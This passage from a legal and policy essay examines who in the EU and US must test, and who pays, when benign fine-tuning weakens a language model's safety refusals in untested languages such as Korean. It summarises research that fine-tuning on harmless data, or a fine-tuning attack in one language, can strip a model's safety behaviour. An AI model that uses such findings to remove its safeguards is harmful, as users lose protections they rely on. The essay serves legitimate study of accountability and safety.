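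For the largest models, the guidelines suggest that the maker has some responsibility for other people's small changes. The Commission requires anyone who modifies one of these models on a large scale to assess systemic risk, partly because the original maker cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such extensive training. This seems to imply that the maker should foresee the effects of more ordinary fine-tuning. The Code also requires safeguards that withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning. But this reasoning covers only models with systemic risk, and the Code addresses deliberate attacks more than a shop's fine-tuning on harmless examples.

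### What changes when the use is high-risk

The Act's rules on high-risk AI systems come closer to requiring a Korean test. They cover AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products, as well as listed uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The Digital Omnibus postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, delays of sixteen and twelve months according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

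Suppose the retailer also uses its fine-tuned model to rank applicants for warehouse jobs, some of whom write in Korean. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Once the rules apply, the retailer would be the provider of a high-risk system even if it had changed only the instructions, because that status depends on the system's purpose and not on the amount of training.

Article 10 would then require its training and test data to reflect the geographical, contextual and behavioural setting in which the system will operate, as far as the purpose requires. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance after launch. None of these articles specifies languages, but if the retailer expects applications in Korean, test data without any Korean would probably not reflect the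 setting.

The provider defines the system's purpose, so it can limit what it has to test. If the retailer bought its ranking software from a vendor, the vendor could state that it is for applications in English and Chinese, and test it only in those languages. That statement would at least warn the retailer that the software was untested in Korean. If the retailer used it on Korean applications anyway, it might become the new provider, but Schnurr points out that the law is unclear when someone widens a system's purpose within a single listed use.

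A provider can also decide that a listed system is not high-risk because it only does preparatory work. The retailer might argue that its software only summarises applications for a human recruiter. If the authorities disagree, they can overrule the decision and require the provider to bring the system into compliance.

### What companies must tell each other

Article 25 covers cases where one company turns another's system into a high-risk one. The Digital Omnibus made the original provider's duties more specific. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the original provider must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", and give it targeted technical access for testing and validation.

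Access for testing is probably the most useful of these for finding spillover, because the new provider could send Korean requests to the original system and compare the answers with those from its own system. The duty to disclose known failures has the same flaw as Thinking Machines Lab's policy, because a company that has never tested Korean has no known Korean failures to disclose. The original provider can avoid all three duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

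Companies that supply parts for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, access and help the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools and components are exempt, but general-purpose AI models are not, even when they are open. If the retailer built its ranking software on Granite, it could therefore expect a written agreement with IBM, although IBM seems unlikely to sign one with every firm that downloads the model. An adapter from Hugging Face would probably count as an open-source component, in which case its uploader would not need an agreement with the retailer.

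Schnurr finds it unclear whether a company that has opted out of the first set of duties still has to help as a supplier. The Act also does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. If the retailer discovered that harmless fine-tuning had weakened the model's Korean, the original provider, which is best placed to warn everyone else, might never hear of it.

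### When an update requires a new assessment

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must assess whether it meets the rules. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If another company makes the modification, that company becomes the new provider.

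Ordinary retraining is hard to classify under this definition. Schnurr describes an employer that regularly retrains its recruitment software on the past year's applications, with the side effect that its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. Whether that is a substantial modification depends partly on what the provider documented beforehand. For systems that keep learning after launch, changes that the provider planned for and documented do not count as substantial if they stay within the limits it set. A provider can therefore reduce later reassessments by describing a wide range of future updates at the start.

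The Blue Guide, the Commission's general handbook on EU product rules, advises that a company need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification has not affected. This older principle is harder to apply to language models. An engineer can usually tell that a washing machine's new door has not affected its motor, but a developer who has fine-tuned a model in English and Chinese may sincerely believe that its Korean is unaffected, and only a test in Korean would show otherwise.

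The Commission has promised to clarify these questions in separate guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Neither had appeared when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. The Commission had published only draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. It released them on 19 May, after missing a February deadline, as Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*.

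Schnurr recommends that the guidelines list examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications, and names fine-tuning on different data as a change that can alter a system's risks. Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, and warns against a definition so broad that companies stop improving their systems. The paper's series had support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a narrow definition, though the paper presents its views as the author's own. A definition of either kind would help little unless the guidelines also make clear that a provider must check each language the system serves before treating that language as unaffected.

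### The four routes under the Act

The next table shows who the Act requires to test in Korean for each of the four spillover routes. The last column describes the position once the high-risk rules apply.

| Route | Ordinary product, such as the shop's assistant | High-risk product, such as software that ranks job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One fine-tuned version serves several languages | Nobody | The system's provider, if its stated purpose includes Korean applications |
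| 2. The model maker puts one market's training into the common model | The model maker, but only for systemic risks and only if the model is in that class | The same, and each system's provider if it adopts the new version |
| 3. Someone republishes an adapter and others reuse it | Nobody | The provider of the system that uses the adapter, but not the uploader |
| 4. A newer base model replaces the old one | The model maker, on the same conditions as in route 2 | The system's provider, unless it can treat the change as planned or Korean as unaffected |

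Even where the table lists someone as responsible, the duty to test Korean is inferred from general rules about risk, accuracy and suitable data, and no court has confirmed it. The clearest gap is in ordinary products built on small models, where the experimental evidence of spillover is also strongest. Cohere must document Tiny Aya but need not evaluate it for systemic risk. The retailer's training would have to be a million times larger to make the retailer a model provider, and its help desk is not a high-risk system.

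In the second route, a maker of small models that fine-tuned its shared model for one market would have to update its documentation, unless the model qualified for the open-source exemption. Firms that build on the model might then learn that the training data had changed, but they would have to find out for themselves how the change affected the model's performance in Korean.

The fourth route can leave a gap even among high-risk systems. In Schnurr's hospital example, the update to the risk-scoring software follows a plan the supplier declared in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. The alarm system that relies on the scores has not changed. Each system can still have a valid assessment although the two now work less well together, and Schnurr finds no clear rule on who is responsible for the combination. A hiring system that receives translations of Korean applications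 from another company's model could have the same problem when that model changes.

A company that has no duty to test under the AI Act may still have to pay for the harm its product causes. The Commission's guidelines, including the one-third threshold, expressly do not apply to liability law.

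## Who can be made to pay?

From 9 December 2026, people in the EU injured by a defective AI assistant should be able to claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The easiest company to sue will usually be the one that put its name on the assistant, even if it did none of the training. Suing the maker of the base model is harder, and people who have only lost money or received worse service have to rely on other laws.

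The change comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 law under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product. The new law expressly covers software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.

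Products released before the cut-off stay under the 1985 law. Tiny Aya and Granite 4.1 both came out before then, so a claim over either base model would probably fall under that law, even if a shop launched its own assistant in 2027.

A directive works through national laws, and many countries are late in passing theirs. In late summer 2026, *EU Product Liability Directive* (Reed Smith, 2026), a law firm's survey of the 27 member states, found that three had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had drafts, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known progress. Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a post on a blog for small businesses. People normally can't enforce a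 directive directly against a private company, so an injured customer in Vienna might have to argue that the court should read the old Austrian law in line with the Directive, or claim against the Austrian state for the delay.

### A customer with a stained coat

Suppose the retailer is a German company that builds its assistant on a version of IBM's Granite released in 2027. An agency fine-tunes the model for the retailer on harmless exchanges in English and Chinese. A Korean-speaking customer in Munich asks the assistant, in Korean, which household cleaners she can mix to get a stain out of her coat. The original model would have warned her, but the fine-tuned one recommends bleach and an acidic limescale remover. The mixture gives off chlorine gas. She spends two nights in hospital and misses two weeks of work, and her coat is ruined.

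The case is invented, and her question is more innocent than most in the spillover experiments, which were open requests for something harmful. The Directive covers losses like hers, but it does not cover many of the other harms that spillover could cause.

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? | Other possible claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital bills and lost wages | Yes | Negligence or breach of contract |
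| Anxiety after the accident | Only if it is a medically recognised condition | Depends on national law |
| The ruined coat | Yes, unless she used it only for work | Negligence or breach of contract |
| Private photos that an assistant deletes from her account | Yes, unless she can recover them at no cost | Breach of contract |
| The price of a coat, after the assistant gave the wrong deadline for returning it | No, because the loss is purely financial | Contract or consumer law |
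| Money lost to a scam message that the assistant helped someone write | No, for the same reason | A claim against the scammer |
| Worse service in Korean | No | Discrimination law, in some cases |

The old law did not cover the first €500 of property damage. Januschewsky points out that the new Directive drops this limit, so it covers damage to even a cheap coat. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The Directive's exclusion of financial losses will matter more as AI systems begin to spend people's money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The Directive would not make the bank liable for those losses.

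### Is bad advice a defective product?

The retailer's best opening argument would be that the customer was hurt by information, not by a product. The Directive's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, exclude information from the definition of a product. The European Union's Court of Justice took a similar view of the old law in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the Court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

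The customer would answer that she is complaining about how the software works. A newspaper prints what a writer has written, whereas the assistant generated the advice itself, and its training determined whether it would warn her. The recitals also support her, because they mention damage that software causes "through its execution" and the expectation that developers design software to prevent hazardous behaviour. No court has decided the point under the new Directive, but her argument seems the better one. Most chatbots produce only text, so if text could never make them defective, there would have been little reason to list AI systems among the products covered.

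The retailer also can't escape liability by calling the assistant a free service, because the Directive covers software that a business supplies online without charge. The answer might differ if the retailer's staff used the assistant internally to draft their own replies. Januschewsky thinks a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer, though ordinary liability for the letters still applies.

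The customer then has to show that the assistant was defective, that is, less safe than people are entitled to expect. The court considers the general public's expectations, the uses the manufacturer could reasonably foresee and the needs of the intended users. The shop could have foreseen her question, because it sells to Korean speakers and its assistant answers them in Korean.

Her best evidence might be the assistant's answers in English. If it reliably warns English-speaking customers about the same two cleaners, few people would expect the warning to depend on the customer's language. The retailer could reply that no assistant is perfect, and that a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. The Directive sets no acceptable rate of dangerous answers, so a court would have to decide how many are too many, and it would probably tolerate very few about a danger printed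 on the bottle.

A notice on the website that the assistant is untested in Korean would not be enough to protect the retailer, because according to the recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Blocking Korean would protect the retailer better, since it would prevent the answer. The AI Act doesn't require anyone to test this assistant in Korean, so the customer can't point to a broken testing rule. But complying with the Act doesn't excuse the retailer either.

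### Proving it

The customer has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That would be nearly impossible if she had only a screenshot, so the Directive gives her two kinds of help.

If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the retailer to disclose relevant evidence. She might present the conversation, her hospital records and the published experiments. The retailer might then have to hand over the fine-tuned model, its training data, its chat logs and any test results, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the retailer to compile the evidence into a form she can understand. Reed Smith warns companies that they may have to disclose messages from their in-house lawyers, which many member states do not treat as confidential.

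If the retailer withholds evidence that it has to disclose, the court must presume that the assistant was defective. But a retailer that never tested its assistant in Korean has no Korean test results to withhold. The customer's expert could still run the comparison, as long as somebody has kept both versions of the model. Suppose the expert asks each version her question 200 times, and the original recommends the dangerous mixture 4 times while the fine-tuned version recommends it 60 times. If fine-tuning only added dangerous answers, it accounts for

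(60 − 4) / 60 ≈ 93%

of them. This would be much better evidence than an average over hundreds of unrelated questions.

But she doesn't need that calculation to win against the retailer. She has to link her injury to a defect in the assistant, and the retailer is liable whether the defect came from the base model or from the fine-tuning. The source of the defect matters if she also sues the agency or IBM, or when the companies divide the damages among themselves.

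The Directive also helps if the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove her case. She then only has to show that a defect is likely, or that the defect is a likely cause of her injury, and the court presumes that point unless the retailer disproves it. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and she would not have to explain how the model works internally. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make this presumption easier to obtain, although the Directive doesn't expressly allow countries to vary it.

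She has three years to sue, counted from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If she learns only from a later test that the assistant was unsafe in Korean, the three years may start then. Normally, she must also sue within ten years of the product going on the market.

### The retailer, the agency and anyone else in the chain

The retailer counts as the manufacturer of the assistant because it had the assistant developed and offers it under its own name. It is also liable for defective components that it built in or allowed others to build in, so it can't defend itself by blaming the agency. The same applies to a travel agency that downloads an adapter and puts the result on its website under its own brand. The travel agency is already the manufacturer of its assistant, so it hardly matters here whether blending two adapters also makes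 it a fine-tuner.

The agency is probably liable too, as the maker of a defective component. It might also be liable under a second rule, which treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, as a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates or increases a danger.

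The second condition is easy to meet if the model gives more dangerous answers in Korean. The first is harder to meet, because IBM presumably foresaw that customers would fine-tune its model. The more carefully IBM described fine-tuning in its risk assessment, the less likely this rule is to cover the agency. The recitals suggest that a change in the level of risk would be enough by itself, but only the articles are legally binding.

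A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that it didn't affect. A multilingual model has no separate Korean part that the adapter could leave unchanged, which weakens any argument by the agency that it trained only the English and Chinese parts.

If several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable to the customer for all of it. Suppose her losses are €20,000 and the agency has gone bankrupt. She can collect the full €20,000 from the retailer, which then has to try to recover the agency's share. She also has a reason to sue more than one company at the start, because the Directive's disclosure rules apply only to defendants, and national law governs access to other companies' evidence.

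Her own mistakes could reduce her compensation. A court is unlikely to blame her for trusting a shop's advice about stains, but it might blame someone who asked how to make an explosive and was injured while making it. If that person injured a neighbour instead, the neighbour could claim against the retailer, and the user's crime would not reduce the retailer's liability. The neighbour would still have to show that the assistant's help contributed to the injury, which would be difficult if the same instructions were easy to find elsewhere.

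### Is the base model defective too?

IBM is the hardest defendant to hold liable, because its model produced the right warning before the agency changed the model, and the maker of a component is liable only if the component itself is defective.

The argument against IBM is that fine-tuning is a foreseeable use of an open model, since it is one of the main reasons to publish the weights. When courts decide whether a product is safe, they must consider its foreseeable uses and the effect of its ability to learn or acquire new features. The agency used harmless examples and ordinary settings. We might well call a cycle helmet defective if it cracked because its owner covered it in ordinary paint, even though it left the factory intact.

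IBM would answer that the agency is a professional that altered the model and then supplied it for other people to use. The agency chose the training data and the settings, and it could have asked the retailer which languages the customers speak. The Directive exempts a component maker if the defect is attributable to the design of the final product. IBM could add that no base model has been shown to keep its refusals in every language after harmless fine-tuning, so the public can't be entitled to expect one that does. Nikkumbh and colleagues cite proposals for hardening a model before fine-tuning, but the fine-tuner applies both of the repairs they tested.

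That last argument is weaker than it looks, because the legal test is the safety the public may expect, and an entire industry can fall short of it. But the customer also has to prove that this particular model was defective. The best evidence of spillover in Korean concerns Tiny Aya, while for IBM's Granite the researchers call the rise likely but not established. IBM's experts would emphasize that difference.

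A court would probably look closely at how IBM presented the model. If IBM advertised Korean and encouraged businesses to fine-tune the model without mentioning that they needed to retest it, the claim against IBM would be serious. If IBM told them to retest every language and supplied the tests, the failure would look more like the agency's. A warning can't make up for a defect in a product, but instructions to professionals help make a component safe to use. On the present evidence, the customer's claim against IBM is possible but much weaker than her claim against the retailer.

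IBM could also argue that the defect arose after it released the model. This defence fails if the defect came from software or a substantial modification that was still within IBM's control. The Directive's definition of control includes modifications by others that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". Read literally, this could cover every modification of IBM's model, because the licence lets anyone modify it. The publisher of any open model would then be answerable for whatever strangers do to it, which can hardly be the intention. According to the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component just by making it technically possible, and a court might apply the same reasoning to an open licence.

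The argument about control is much stronger against a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, because the company runs the training, holds the finished weights and can replace the base model later. If it replaces the model with a new version that is more dangerous in Korean, it can't defend itself by pointing out that the old one was safe when released. Companies that keep their models can fix them more easily, but they also remain liable for longer.

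Open models may fall outside the Directive, which doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A student who uploads a defective adapter as a hobby would be exempt, and a shop that put the adapter into its product would be liable instead. IBM's position is less certain because it gives Granite away but is a business that sells related services. Januschewsky doubts that the exemption covers even a free tool on a company's website, but isn't sure. Tiny Aya's ban on commercial use probably stops it from counting as open-source, because the recitals describe open-source software as software that anyone may freely use, change and share.

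IBM and Cohere are also based outside the EU, so the customer can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU, as well as the manufacturer. When a German agency downloads a model from an American website, it isn't obvious who the importer is, and it could be the agency.

### Can a company plead ignorance?

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew. In a 1997 case on the old law, an adviser to the Court of Justice gave the example of research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could reasonably have missed.

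The research on spillover is much easier to find. Nikkumbh and colleagues trace the warning signs back to 2024, when Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can undo a model's safety training. In 2025, Poppi and colleagues showed that a fine-tuning attack in one language carries over to others. Hawkins and colleagues tested fine-tuning on harmless data across languages in a paper for a leading machine-learning conference, held in Seoul in 2026, and concluded that testing only in English "provides inadequate assurance for deployment". The Korean results followed in November. All of this research appeared before any product could fall under the new Directive.

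These findings make it very hard to argue that a defect of this kind was undiscoverable, especially since a test in Korean costs so little. They don't prove that any particular assistant is defective. A company with a large commercial model would gain little by pointing out that nobody has published such a test on a model like its own, because it could have run one itself. The defence that a defect was undiscoverable is more plausible in a language with no reliable guard, though a native speaker could still read the answers.

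Countries may also abolish this defence or keep existing rules that exclude it. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will keep it for most products, so a company could be able to use the defence in Germany but not in Finland for the same assistant.

Ignorance counts for more in an ordinary negligence claim, because courts ask what a reasonable company in the defendant's position would have done. A small shop might be forgiven for not reading conference papers in December 2026, though that excuse will weaken each year. An agency that sells multilingual fine-tuning has less of an excuse, and a model maker with its own safety researchers has hardly any.

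### What contracts can and can't do

Amazon's terms make "you and your end users" responsible for what customers do with its AI services. Such a clause has no effect on an injured person's claim under the Directive, whether or not the customer accepted the terms. Article 15 forbids both contracts and national laws from limiting or excluding a company's liability, for example by capping compensation.

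Companies can still shift the cost among themselves. Suppose the retailer had trained its model through Thinking Machines Lab's service, on the standard terms, and a court held both companies liable for the customer's €20,000. She could collect it from either company, however they later divided the cost. If Thinking Machines paid, it could demand reimbursement from the retailer, whose duty to cover such claims has no cap. If the retailer paid, the terms would normally limit what it could recover to the past year's fees or $100. National contract law might strike down a very one-sided clause.

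The Directive expressly protects agreements in which a manufacturer promises not to pass the cost back to a small company whose software it builds into its product. EU law defines a small company as one with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. An agency with ten employees could therefore ask the retailer to waive its claims in advance. The European Union allows this to protect innovation by small developers. The injured customer loses nothing as long as the retailer can pay, and she can still sue the agency if the retailer is bankrupt or uninsured.

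### Harms that the Directive leaves out

The customer who loses the price of a coat because of a wrong deadline has no claim under the Directive, but may well have one against the shop under contract law. A Canadian tribunal decided a similar case in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt didn't have to show why the chatbot had made the mistake.

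Discrimination law might help customers who get consistently worse service in Korean. The EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000 applies to goods, services and employment, and it covers ethnic origin but does not mention language. A Korean speaker would therefore have to argue indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral practice puts people of a particular ethnic origin at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. Testing an assistant only in English and Chinese could be such a practice. The customer would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm, and once the facts suggest discrimination, the company has to disprove it.

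The shop could argue that it has few Korean customers and can't test every language. This argument is reasonable for a language it doesn't claim to serve, but weaker if it invites Korean customers to use the assistant. A single dangerous answer would also be poor evidence of discrimination. The claimant would need to compare the assistant's answers across languages, and the disclosure rules of the Product Liability Directive don't apply to discrimination claims. The law seems more likely to help a job applicant whom a fine-tuned hiring system ranks lower for writing in Korean, because the loss is larger and the scores are easier to compare.

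In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims like these easier by helping people prove fault under national law. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. For systems that are not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where this link was excessively difficult to prove. The directive would therefore have helped the job applicant more than the customer with the coat. It would not have made companies liable without fault.

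The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. After a debate in October, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the European Parliament is split over whether to revive it. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. But that Act would not require anyone to compensate our customer. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, discussed the gaps that the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the supply chain.

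### In the United States

American liability law varies by state. An injured user can usually sue over a defective product or for negligence, which requires showing that a company failed to take reasonable care. In many states, a claim over a defective design requires evidence that a reasonable, safer design was available. The SafeGrad and data-mixing experiments could supply some of that evidence against a fine-tuner, though both repairs also made some models refuse more harmless questions.

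Many courts hold a component maker liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and the integration made the product defective. A company that publishes a model and never hears of the shop has done little to integrate it, so it is less exposed to liability than a company that trains the shop's version on its own servers.

One chatbot case has already tested this rule. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and accepted that Google could be liable as a component maker if, as Garcia alleged, it had played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. The parties agreed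 to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true. Other families have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. None of these cases is about fine-tuning or a language that nobody tested.

Section 230, the law that blocked the Rohingya plaintiffs' claims, may not protect chatbot companies, because a chatbot writes its own answers instead of passing on users' posts. Courts have not settled the question.

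Some members of Congress want clearer rules. In 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. More recently, senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. These senators are mainly concerned with misuse and cyberattacks by rogue AI agents, so their proposals may do little for a customer who gets bad advice from a small model.

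### Users in other countries

The Product Liability Directive protects anyone injured by a defective product, regardless of nationality or residence. A Korean tourist in Munich therefore has the same claim as a German. Someone who uses the German retailer's assistant at home in Seoul can usually sue the retailer in Germany, where it is based. But under the EU's rules on cross-border claims, the German court would normally apply Korean law if the retailer also offered the assistant in Korea. Korea's Product Liability Act covers manufactured goods, and it is uncertain whether it applies to software on its own, so the claimant might have to prove negligence instead.

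Suing at home is often cheaper, but the court needs a reason to hear the case and the company needs assets it can reach. The Ethiopian petitioners could sue Meta in Kenya because of a content review centre in Nairobi. A company that releases its model's weights for anyone to download may have no office, staff or property in the country where the model causes harm. The most practical defendant is then the local shop that runs the assistant, and if the shop is too small to pay, the victim may get nothing.

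Users have cheaper options than a lawsuit, but these rarely lead to compensation. They can ask a consumer authority to investigate a local company, or complain about a multinational to an OECD national contact point. Every government that adheres to the OECD's guidelines for business must maintain one of these offices, which can mediate but can't order anyone to pay. Whichever route the user takes, the most useful first step is to save the whole conversation, with the date and the exact wording in the original language, because the company may replace the model before anyone can repeat the question.

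## Who should bear the harm?

No single party should bear the harm of spillover in every case. Which company can most easily find the fault depends on how the change reached the user, and that company is often not the one that can most easily pay. Someone has to test the model before people use it, and someone has to compensate them when testing fails. If nobody has either duty, the injured person bears the loss. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) point out in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that leaving the loss there is also a decision. A loss stays where it falls only because the state protects whoever caused it from having to pay.

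### The cheapest way to avoid an accident

Calabresi and Melamed, two American legal writers, argue that an efficient accident law would minimize the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. It would therefore usually place the loss on the party that could have avoided the accident most cheaply, whom lawyers call the cheapest cost avoider. A party that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

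Consider again the customer in Munich whom the shop's assistant told to mix bleach with limescale remover. The shop bought its fine-tuned model from an agency, which had built it on IBM's Granite. As in the earlier example about blocking Korean, suppose the shop gets 10,000 Korean messages a year and fine-tuning adds about 0.8 unsafe answers. If one unsafe answer in a hundred causes an injury costing €20,000, the expected harm is

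0.8 × 1/100 × €20,000 = €160 a year

Suppose also that testing and repairing one fine-tuned model in Korean costs €400 a year, and that IBM could protect 5,000 such shops by spending €500,000 a year to make Granite resist the effect. These sums are invented, and the example assumes that both precautions work perfectly.

| Who takes the precaution | Cost per shop | Harm avoided per shop |
|---|---|---|
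| Each shop tests its own model | €400 | €160 |
| The agency tests one model that it sells to ten shops | €40 | €160 |
| IBM hardens the base model for 5,000 shops | €100 | €160 |

The agency is the cheapest cost avoider here. If it sold the model to only two shops, its cost would be €200 per shop, and IBM could avoid the harm for less. The result depends on how many shops can share the cost of a precaution, and very little on who seems most to blame. It also depends on whether hardening works, and nobody has shown that it does for every language.

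A shop that had to test alone would spend €400 to prevent €160 of harm. American courts sometimes judge carelessness by this kind of comparison, called the Learned Hand test after the judge who proposed it. By that test the shop was not careless, so the customer would pay her own hospital bills. Calabresi and Hirschoff proposed a test for strict liability instead, in which the court decides only which side was better placed to judge whether the precaution was worth its cost and to act on that judgment. The shop knows far more about its assistant than the customer does, so it would pay even if its decision not to test was reasonable.

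Courts often can't tell who the cheapest cost avoider is. In that case, Calabresi and Melamed would place the loss on whoever can most cheaply bargain with the party that could prevent the accident. That is probably the shop, because it has a contract with the agency and could insist on testing in Korean, while the customer has never heard of the agency.

Calabresi and Melamed also accept that what is efficient depends on how wealth is distributed. This matters for small languages because compensation usually includes lost wages, so the same injury is valued at less when the victims are poor, and a test in their language looks less worthwhile. But efficiency is only one of the grounds Calabresi and Melamed recognise for giving people rights. Another is that a society may want everyone to have a minimum of certain goods, such as education and bodily integrity. On that ground, Korean speakers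 could be entitled to a basic level of safety even where testing in Korean costs more than the harm it prevents.

### When many people contribute

Responsibility can also be assigned on grounds other than cost. Thompson (1980), a political theorist, described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson thought it a mistake to blame only the person at the top or the organisation as a whole. In his view, an official is responsible for an outcome to the extent that they helped cause it and acted willingly, and officials can offer different excuses under each condition.

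In our case, the agency's engineer might say that the original model would have given the same advice. We could test this by asking the original and fine-tuned models the same question. The shop's manager might say they did not know about the risk to Korean, as a defendant might in a negligence claim.

*Accountability in a computerized society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) applied the problem to software and added three more barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while denying liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits all four for machine learning. Air Canada blamed the computer in its chatbot case, and Thinking Machines Lab's "as is" terms are an example of ownership without liability.

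Thompson's officials worked for the same government. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the problem is harder with AI, because each company in the chain keeps control of its own part and sells access to it. A company usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but no one further along the chain. They call this limit the accountability horizon. To assess a risk, someone needs to know both how the model was made and how people will use it, and often no company knows both.

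Who should answer to the customer with the ruined coat depends on the approach. On cost alone, the agency should pay, or the shop if a court can't identify the cheapest cost avoider. Thompson's approach is to look for the people at either firm who decided not to test Korean. Cobbe and colleagues would be wary of placing the whole burden on the shop. A small business depends on a large AI service far more than the service depends on it, so it has to accept the service's standard terms.

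Whether the shop should bear the loss therefore depends on its bargaining power. It can probably get an agency with ten employees to test the model in Korean, but it can't expect Amazon to rewrite a contract for it.

### The model maker

A model maker can do safety work that no shop could do for its own assistant, and do it once for everyone who builds on the model. Peppin and colleagues report that researchers at Cohere's research lab collected refusals from another model, used software to translate them into 101 languages, and trained Aya 101, an early relative of Tiny Aya, on them. Human experts judged that this cut harmful answers to hostile prompts by 78% to 89%, though the general quality of the answers fell.

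Model makers also encourage the fine-tuning that causes the harm. The makers of all three model families that Hawkins and colleagues tested advertise support for all nine languages in the study, but they don't publish how much text they used in each. Nikkumbh and colleagues call their kind of fine-tuning "the default use of an open model". A company that profits from this use, through paid services or a larger market for its other products, can't reasonably treat it as an accident.

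But a maker of open models doesn't know who fine-tunes them, on what data or for which users. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, explains that the law treats open models more lightly because once a developer has given up control, the burden should move to whoever deploys the model. If IBM had to pay for every injury caused by any model derived from Granite, it might stop publishing the weights. Speakers of small languages would then lose models they can adapt themselves, and researchers would find it much harder to study spillover. Teichmann warns that too wide an exemption leaves powerful open models unregulated, while one that is too narrow deters useful releases.

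A narrower duty would avoid most of this. Before each release, the maker could fine-tune its own model on a standard set of harmless examples and publish the refusal rates before and after, in every language the model can answer in. This requires little computing and no knowledge of customers. An agency that ignored a bad published result should pay the damages, but the maker should pay part of them if it hid the result or skipped the test.

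The duty should not depend on which languages the maker advertises. Otherwise IBM could escape the duty by deleting Korean from a web page, even though the model still answered in Korean.

### The fine-tuner

The fine-tuner made the change and has both versions of the model before any customer sees the new one, so most of the practical advice is for fine-tuners. Hawkins and colleagues recommend that people who fine-tune and deploy models test them in several languages wherever users might raise dangerous subjects, and take particular care with small models.

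A strict version of this duty could end much of the work on small languages. A volunteer in Senegal might want to fine-tune Tiny Aya on Wolof stories to improve its Wolof. The training might take an evening on a laptop, but testing all 70 of the model's languages at €400 each would cost €28,000. The volunteer would probably give up, and Wolof speakers would be left with a model that writes their language badly. This would not make anyone in Seoul safer, because nobody there was going to use the Wolof version.

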